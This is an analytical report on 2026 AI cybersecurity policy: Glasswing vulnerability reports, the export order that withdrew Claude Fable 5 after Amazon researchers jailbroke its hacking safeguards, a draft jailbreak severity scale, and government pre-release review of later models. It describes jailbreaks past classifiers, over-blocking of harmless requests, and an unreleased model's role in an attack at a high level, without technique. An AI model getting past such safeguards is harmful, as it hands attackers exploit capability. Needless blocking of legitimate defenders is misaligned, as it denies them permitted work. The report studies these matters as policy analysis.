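- **Unchecked reports.** Anthropic sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because they had asked for everything. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only 6,376 of 37,966.
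- **Inflated severity.** Where both had rated the same flaw, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and maintainers only 51.3%, as Garrity found. Reviewers paid by Anthropic had agreed with Claude far more often in April.
- **Installation.** A repair counts once the maintainer publishes it, whether or not anyone has installed it.

One maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, leads curl, a program that millions of devices use to transfer data. By November, he had assessed 25 of Anthropic's 34 published reports on it. He rejected 19 because they did not describe security flaws and rated the other six as low in severity. Curl is well tested, so Anthropic's results there may be worse than average, but rejecting false reports still takes maintainers time. Anthropic was also slow to pass on real flaws. In at least 18 cases, the software's maintainer had published a fix before Anthropic's report arrived.

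VulnCheck traced 442 flaws with public identification numbers to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. Garrity took this as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. But the number could equally be low because defenders repaired the flaws in time, or because attackers had plenty of easier ones to choose from, so it is weak evidence about whether the delay worked.

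Glasswing probably helped large companies with their own security teams a good deal. The head start was too short for the open-source projects in Anthropic's count, given how fast they could make repairs. Most of the reported flaws were still unfixed in November, months after a comparable open-weight model came out.

### Choosing the defenders

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. That matters commercially as well as for safety, because participants such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and their competitors outside the programme had to use weaker models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners and also sold access to the model through their cloud services. Even without favouritism, it is a problem for a private company to choose who gets access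 first and offer the rest no independent appeal.

Anthropic replied that it chose organisations by how much harm an attack on them could do. For most of the partners added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing by potential harm is defensible and explains why companies such as Apple and Microsoft came first. Anthropic had also discussed the model with American officials and, by its own account, needed the US government's permission to admit ENISA, so it did not choose entirely alone. At the launch it suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run such work, but in October it was still vetting applicants itself.

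Another objection is that caution was good for business. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compared the launch to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 and saw elements of a publicity stunt in both. While Mythos Preview was ahead of its competitors, Anthropic had little to lose by waiting and could build up interest before selling it. The free credits also introduced large customers to a product they would later pay for. But Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model for two months, and the UK institute's results show that it did not invent the danger. Its motives were probably mixed. Because the decision served both safety and sales, it doesn't show which one Anthropic would choose if they conflicted.

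Smaller and foreign defenders had the strongest complaint. All eleven launch partners were American, and even after June the programme had only about 200 members. Anthropic itself estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It answered that it was widening access as fast as it safely could. Meanwhile, it offered Claude Security, shared its search tools with trusted security teams on request and let open-source maintainers apply for access. Repairs to shared software also protect people outside the programme if the updates are installed. For example, a clinic in Kenya that uses Firefox benefits when Mozilla fixes it.

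But those repairs do not fix every weakness that the model could exploit. The simulated networks that Mythos Preview compromised in external tests had outdated software, badly configured systems and reused passwords. These problems are common in small organisations without security staff, and software companies cannot fix them remotely. The UK institute advised these organisations to install updates promptly, control who can log in, configure systems securely and keep thorough logs.

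## Claude Fable 5: released, withdrawn and restored

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, with filters meant to stop users from using its hacking skills. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before letting any foreign national use the model. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it shut the model down for everyone. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial model already in public use.

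| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues its order, and Anthropic shuts down both models |
| 26 June | The department lets a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the order |
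| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

### From a phone call to a shutdown

In the week of the launch, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, the government learned of the finding when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that the hacking abilities of all frontier models worried him. Nolan notes that an unnamed source gave Politico a different account, in which the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

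On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Anthropic left them running. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order shortly after 5 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

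The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising the company would have to take the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). A British member of Parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the United Kingdom had been using Fable 5 when it went offline.

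### Conflicting accounts

Officials gave several reasons for the order, though in public they mostly talked about the jailbreak. Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The White House also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Albergotti's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026). Anthropic replied that officials had never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak.

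National security officials already distrusted Anthropic's list of partners. The government had approved the 111 organisations that Anthropic said would get Mythos. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company soon after the government asked it to.

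Accounts differ on whether the government objected to Fable 5 before the launch. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) cites an official who said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release. A person close to the company added that Anthropic had told officials the launch date several times without hearing an objection.

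Both accounts could be true if the official meant the talks on 12 June, when Fable 5 was already public. But the Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before the launch. One part of the government may therefore have opposed a release that another part had accepted. None of these reports cites a written approval or objection.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that they reluctantly issued the order after he refused. Anthropic does not dispute that it wanted to keep the model running, and argued that the jailbreak was too minor to justify a recall.

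Many people suspected retaliation. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Sacks denied any connection. In August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism, as Fortune (2026) reported. The ruling makes the suspicion reasonable but does not prove it, because it concerned a different department and order. Officials' neutral explanation for singling out Anthropic was that no other company's model on the market had reached the level of Mythos.

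### What the safeguards were meant to stop

Since Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, only its safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted defenders. Anthropic combined refusal training, classifiers and monitoring because it expected each layer to fail sometimes. When a classifier blocked a request to Fable 5, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead.

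After the models returned, Anthropic published the four categories that its hacking classifiers use.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5 should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk, with honest uses | Writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models cannot find | Block |
| Low-risk, with honest uses | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow much of it, but block a large share as a precaution |
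| Benign | Debugging, installing updates, analysing logs | Allow |

Anthropic calls this precautionary blocking a safety margin. A classifier can't perfectly separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so Anthropic set it to block many that were probably harmless, and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also limits the damage from a jailbreak. Someone who gets a borderline request past the classifier may obtain only routine help that Anthropic had blocked out of caution, while getting a working attack on an unknown flaw would take a much better jailbreak.

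A narrow jailbreak, unlike a universal one, unlocks only one behaviour. Before the launch, Anthropic's staff, outside companies, the US government and UK AISI together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, although UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief early test.

Anthropic warned at the launch that probably nobody could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official later used this warning against the company, complaining that it knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. The complaint is accurate, but it applies to every developer. Reddie argues in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that a rule requiring perfect safeguards might leave no useful frontier models.

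### What Amazon's researchers obtained

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company gave the same problems to other models, less capable ones found the same flaws. These included Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from China's Moonshot AI that no American export order could withdraw. Every model Anthropic tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had entered the safety margin but had not reached any ability unique to Mythos.

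Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the flaws were either already public or planted for the test. She considered the work ordinary defence that no developer could block without making a model worse at repairing software.

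More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order, arguing that other leading models had the same issue (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). The number of signatories is less persuasive than it seems, because Moussouris was apparently the only outside expert who had read the report.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that this particular output gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence that the technique was harmless, because testing it on easy flaws cannot show whether it would also have worked on hard ones. Anthropic did not report the more important experiment, which was to try the technique on flaws that only a model like Mythos can find. A cautious official could therefore accept all of Anthropic's results and still want the gap closed before an attacker explored it. That concern would justify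 asking for a quick repair, but hardly a worldwide shutdown.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that, in over 99% of cases, blocks the technique described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure does not measure resistance to jailbreaks in general.

The new classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but Anthropic did not say by how much. Even a small increase would affect many requests, because harmless ones vastly outnumber attacks. If programmers sent Fable 5 ten million harmless requests a day, a rise of half a percentage point in false alarms would divert another 50,000 of them to the weaker model. After the restoration, Moussouris complained about "trigger-happy guardrails" that shut out defenders while the flaws remained.

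Public accounts differ on how the government's testers judged the safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new versions and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. An American official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and asked for more. Both accounts could be true, since safeguards can be strong overall and still have a particular hole, but neither comes from a published CAISI assessment.

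### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no common way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. The draft has five levels of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS): none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

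An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds the scores to get a level. The assessor may then raise the level, for instance if nobody can fix the weakness soon, but may not lower it. If the jailbreak scores zero on the first criterion, capability gain, the scoring stops at CJS-0. The table applies the criteria to Amazon's finding as an illustration.

| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's finding |
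|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets further beyond existing tools | Zero, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right |
| Breadth | The technique works on more targets and tasks | Low: it worked on several flaws, but only for one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into an attack takes less work and skill | Low: the researchers did part of the work by hand |
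| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain the technique more easily | Uncertain: the report was private, but the requests resembled ordinary work |

On Anthropic's evidence, the finding rates CJS-0 whatever the other three scores are. Sacks thought the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon operable, which would imply a high capability gain and probably a much higher level. The scale is useful here because it narrows a broad dispute about safety to whether the jailbroken model gave attackers anything they could not get elsewhere, which both sides could test.

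But Anthropic drafted the scale just after this dispute, and the criterion that can end the scoring is the one on which its own case was strongest. The draft also has the usual weakness of judgements about marginal risk. Anthropic illustrates marginal risk with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed it then would have been severe, while one that reveals it today scores zero because every scanner detects it. That is sensible for an old, well-known flaw, but a jailbreak that unlocks general hacking skill would also score lower each time a rival released a stronger model with weaker safeguards.

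### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses these letters to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction, and they take effect immediately, without public consultation. The department has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) therefore does not treat the tool as new, but it calls the order's breadth unprecedented. Earlier letters concerned particular customers, whereas this one covered every foreign national in the world.

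Lutnick cited two legal powers. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Under a separate regulation, BIS can require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking skill gave BIS some factual basis for seeing such a risk, but the law firm found no precedent for using that risk to restrict foreigners from every country.

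Both powers apply only to exports. American law also recognises a "deemed export", which occurs when someone in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign national there. That definition fits a foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the weights, but it fits a customer poorly, because the customer sends a prompt and receives an answer while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers.

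Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, an analysis for Lawfare, separates three things that the government might control:

- The weights are the clearest case, but a rule about them would reach only employees and others who handle the file.
- Particular answers might count as technology if they contained information necessary to develop or use something already under export control, such as equipment for cyberattacks.
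- Access to the running model is the hardest to defend. The government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, so that only a complete ban would work.

Rozenshtein considered the legal framework plausible on its face, but wrote before the letter became public. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which draws on the published letter, is more sceptical. It points out that Lutnick required a licence for the models themselves and did not mention particular answers, which removes much of the support for the second theory. BIS had also explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

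The government's best reply is that access begins to look like a transfer if it lets a foreigner reproduce part of the technology. This could happen through distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of copying its models' abilities this way. The Harvard essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the regulations expressly exclude that version from the rule on deemed exports.

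Past practice also counts against the order. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of software as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the law to such use, which suggests that members thought BIS lacked that power.

The Harvard essay's reading is more convincing for the order Lutnick actually issued. His remark to Amodei makes that order even harder to defend. If the aim was to take the models offline for everyone, the department used a power over foreign access to cut off Americans too, which none of these theories supports.

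Legion, a litigation technology company with employees in Canada, sued the United States on 23 June after losing access to Fable 5, as The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported. The department withdrew the order a week later, and no ruling had become public by early December 2026.

### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington by Sunday 14 June. By Tuesday the talks had stalled, but the two sides kept working on the safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Fortune (2026). He allowed Anthropic's foreign staff, as well as a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5.

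Fable 5 stayed offline for another five days, although it had far stronger filters than Mythos 5. That makes sense if officials trusted a list of known users more than a filter on a model open to the public. The sequence also shows how poorly the original order fitted the jailbreak. Amazon's report was about getting past Fable 5's filters, but the order also took Mythos 5 away from defenders who were supposed to use it without those filters.

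On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the order, citing a new BIS evaluation of the risk of diversion, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. On the same day Anthropic announced four undertakings:

- It will give the government early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with staff to help test both before a broad release.
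- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for the government's tests.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Anthropic also opened a programme for researchers to report jailbreaks, and said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels day and night. It promised to start putting protections in place against the most severe class of jailbreak as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

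The four commitments are voluntary, and Anthropic said some of them continue existing work. It had let the government test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch, so the first commitment is to more of a process that had already failed to prevent the dispute. None of the four requires Anthropic to wait for approval, and the company will presumably be the first to judge which models and jailbreaks qualify. The law firm Spencer Fane titled its analysis of the settlement *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

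### Notice, reasons, evidence and appeal

An emergency can justify very short notice, and this case showed why governments might want the power to issue emergency orders. Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide within five hours of receiving the letter, which would have been impossible if the weights had been published. If Amazon had found a universal jailbreak, a few days of consultation might have been too long. But officials had known about the launch in advance, and ordinary customers had no warning of the withdrawal.

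Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials' explanations elsewhere did not make clear what the company had to do to get the order lifted. Anthropic could repair a filter if the problem was the jailbreak, but it might need to vet its users if the risk was foreign intelligence services. One official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which Anthropic could not do for it. In 2023, by contrast, Italy's data protection authority published conditions and deadlines for ChatGPT's return.

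The evidence was thin when the government demanded the shutdown. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only a verbal account of one potential jailbreak. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He referred members to CAISI for the assessment itself, S&P Global (2026) reported. Officials may have had useful results from pre-launch tests, but they had only about a day to examine Amazon's claim before making the demand. Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, since the rules for such letters did not require it.

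Anthropic could apply for licences, but only to the department that had imposed the order. In practice, it had to negotiate. Tom Brown, one of its founders, went through the models' behaviour line by line with government specialists, and the heads of several agencies gradually approved the changes. Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion, could send its best engineers to Washington for two weeks, but a small developer might not have survived the wait.

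Anthropic bears some of the blame for the shutdown. *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* (Uren, 2026) argues that the company should have agreed to reassess its safeguards when officials asked, especially given its poor relations with the White House. A voluntary pause of a few days would have been much less damaging than the shutdown. But Uren also thought that phone calls from Amazon's chief executive were a poor way to manage national security risks. Companies still need a rule that specifies when they must stop, even if they are willing to please officials.

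Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* described the result as a licensing regime of the worst kind, because the government intervened after release without agreed thresholds or a formal testing process. Anthropic, which supports a statutory power to block unsafe releases, made much the same objection. Kessler was more satisfied, and told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the testing arrangements in Executive Order 14409. President Trump had signed the order ten days before the letter, and it describes those arrangements as voluntary.

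## GPT-5.6 and government review before release

On 26 June 2026, two weeks after the Commerce Department's order against Claude Fable 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations instead of the public. The Trump administration had requested the limited release but not ordered it. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. The review between the two releases grew out of nearly three years of dealings between developers and the US government, most of them voluntary.

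### From a reporting rule to testing agreements

The main exception was a rule from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. From January 2024, developers whose models posed risks to national security had to send the Commerce Department safety test results and other information before releasing the models. Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024) explains that the department relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president some control over the economy. The department would not say which companies had to comply. Industry groups complained that government review would slow innovation, although developers only had to report and did not need permission to release.

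President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) notes that the test results covered by the order included whether users could trick a model into bypassing its safeguards, the kind of weakness Amazon later reported in Fable 5. A source told Axios that an agreed way to rate jailbreaks might have averted the export controls on Anthropic. That is plausible, but a rule about sharing test results would not by itself have created a rating scale.

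Voluntary testing continued after the reporting rule ended. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to let the body now called CAISI test their models. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to submit new models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

CAISI gets access to a model while the developer can still change it, and sometimes tests the safeguards too, as it did with Fable 5. Quartz reported that CAISI also evaluated GPT-5.6 and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer CAISI's questions. The model drew scrutiny partly because of its abilities in coding, biology and cybersecurity.

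In Mint's *Sam Altman reveals OpenAI modified ChatGPT-5.6 after US government testing*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government's testers reported their findings to OpenAI, which then proposed a fix or argued that the behaviour was desirable. He said OpenAI had made "many changes" and praised the testers' skill, but he gave no examples, so his account does not show whether the flaws they found were serious or minor.

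CAISI's operating budget is $15 million, far less than the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates CAISI needs to carry out its part of Trump's AI action plan, Axios reported.

UK AISI also relies on developers' consent. It tests models' skills in hacking, biology and chemistry, their ability to act independently, their safeguards and their influence on people, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that the time the institute's staff needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, though they could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. Safeguards clearly improved, but these figures cannot show how much of the improvement came from the institute's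 work with developers.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill led the Trump administration to speed up its plans for reviewing frontier models. Trump was due to sign an executive order in late May 2026 but cancelled the ceremony at the last minute, saying he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. According to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*, officials had considered requiring government approval, and an earlier draft had allowed 90 days for review. The order he signed on 2 June made participation voluntary and cut the review period to 30 days.

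Section 3 of the White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up the process. They had to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials.

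A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government then choose those partners together.

The order counts the 30 days back from release to the partners, though some news reports described them as a period before public release. The 30 days are only a maximum, so a developer could give officials access for a single day and still comply with the wording. The order does not specify how long partners should have the model before the public gets it.

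David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, wrote that developers could fit 30 days of review into their other preparations without delaying a launch. He had been told these were calendar days, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). He also said the process was meant for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not for every new version.

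The order's final safeguard for developers is that nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. But this limit applies only to that section, and ten days later the Commerce Department used its separate export powers to require a licence for Fable 5. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a developer could not sue under it if a review took longer than 30 days.

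Ropes & Gray warned that a classified threshold could leave developers unsure whether their models qualified, and that the choice of partners could have large commercial effects. The firm also noted that the final say went to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI. There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret, because a published hacking test could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. The case for keeping the rules for choosing partners or settling disagreements secret seems weaker.

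### Thirteen days with GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6 came in three versions: Sol, the most capable; Terra, for everyday work; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. The request held back all three, although OpenAI described Terra's general performance as comparable to that of GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. But all three improved strongly on a hacking benchmark when given more time to reason, so officials may have had grounds for including Terra and Luna.

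OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol performed about as well as Mythos Preview on one test of writing exploits while producing a third as much output. Sol found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "Critical" hacking threshold in its own framework.

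OpenAI trained the models to refuse prohibited hacking requests and added classifiers that check answers as the model writes them. In riskier cases, the system can pause an answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. The company also ran automated searches for universal jailbreaks, using computing equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI processor. It wanted to learn from the preview whether legitimate users could still work normally, which testing attacks in a laboratory cannot show.

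OpenAI said it released GPT-5.6 in phases partly because of uncertainty about how people might combine the model with other tools. The company had therefore accepted the case for some staging, so nobody outside the talks can tell how much the government's request delayed public release.

The company objected more clearly to the method, writing that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, companies, cyber defenders and foreign partners. Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", as TechCentral reported. On the day the executive order was signed, OpenAI had called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models by CAISI before release. These positions are consistent, since a government can test a model without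 deciding who may buy it.

Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list of customers. OpenAI said in its announcement only that it had told the government which partners were participating. The Los Angeles Times reported in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) that the administration had approved each of the roughly 20 customers. Altman's complaint fits the newspaper's account better, because OpenAI would still have chosen its own customers if it had only sent officials a list.

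It was equally unclear how the review ended. Quartz reported that the administration had approved the general release, and Altman said the process had involved the Commerce Secretary, the Treasury Secretary and the National Cyber Director. But according to Axios, the White House said on 7 July that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision. That may be true in law, since the order gave no one the power to approve a release. In practice, OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's best models offline, and it waited until officials had stopped raising problems before it went ahead with the release.

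If the government made no decision, it had nothing to explain, customers left off the list had no ruling to challenge, and the public had no official to hold responsible if the release went wrong. In Bovens's terms, the officials were a forum that could judge OpenAI's conduct and impose consequences if it refused, but they denied responsibility for the judgement.

Altman spoke much more warmly of the process after it ended, calling it "very productive" on the day of general release. He had reason to stay on good terms with the officials who would review his next model. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, complained to Axios of "far too much confusion" about the vetting.

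### The unpublished framework

On 4 August the White House presented its framework for future reviews to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration had no plans to publish it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that those present agreed to the arrangement.

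The framework is known only through press reports and people familiar with the meeting. It reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, without clearly defining either condition. Under the framework, developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. Testing at that stage is more relevant to what the public will use than testing an early version, but it leaves less time to correct a serious fault. Officials from several agencies carry out the review.

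During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that records who uses it, and the developer's employees have limited access. If that description is right, the framework also limits internal use of unreleased models, one of which took part in the July attack on Hugging Face.

Smaller developers objected to their exclusion from the talks. Nolan cites a source who said only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. Smaller and open-source developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. Even companies that wanted to submit an open-weight model did not know whether they could. Smaller developers could also gain from the exclusion, since they avoid a review that slows their larger rivals.

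The gap is hard to defend on security grounds. The officials worried most about Chinese open-weight models, which the framework apparently does not cover and which nobody can recall after publication. The most likely explanation is that a Chinese developer has little reason to give the NSA an unreleased model, but that does not explain leaving out American open-weight models.

Critics from opposing camps objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, argued that a rulebook known only to technology companies cannot protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes AI regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to put a civilian agency in charge whose work the public could see and question.

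### The dispute over British testing

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to a Politico report described by Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior official said that the administration wanted to secure American systems first and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model.

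Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute, saying that only certain American organisations could use it and that it was working with the government to widen access. The institute had, however, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to a letter from its director, Henry de Zoete, to a parliamentary committee, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. That test could be consistent with the official's account if American testers had gone first.

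Giving American defenders a short time to prepare is a sensible aim, and Project Glasswing was based on the same reasoning. But if governments test in turn, either the second has less time before launch or the launch is delayed. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, notes that Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna were all released on 22 September, two days before the request became public. The institute could then use the public versions, but it would still need the developers' help to test the models without safeguards.

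The administration dropped the request in October. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, cited a Telegraph report that developers could again give the institute early access. The episode lasted less than three weeks in public, but it showed how much UK AISI depends on permission, first from the company and then from a foreign government, even though it has more money than any comparable public body.

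### How officials reviewed later models

Public information about the reviews after GPT-5.6 is patchy.

| Model | Release in 2026 | What is public about outside review |
|---|---|---|
| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | July | Google said it gave the US government access before release |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September, to selected cyber defenders first | The US government and UK AISI both tested it before release |
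| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September | The White House wanted American tests before British ones |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | None | OpenAI withheld it by its own decision |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | The non-profit SecureBio tested it before release, and UK AISI published hacking tests on 1 December |
| Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn | No account of an American review had become public by early December |

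GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for hacking. Altman confirmed that the US government had reviewed it and stressed that OpenAI did not have to take part: "But we of course did it" (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*). The release began on 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*, companies in OpenAI's Daybreak cybersecurity programme got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow within days. A few days would have let defenders start looking for flaws, but repairs under Glasswing were slow, which suggests that they could not have fixed many.

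UK AISI's later results suggest that a review can quickly go out of date. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The designers had reviewed the network's security and, unlike the designers of many such exercises, had not planted any way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra, released eight weeks after Sol reached the public, succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the other. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12.

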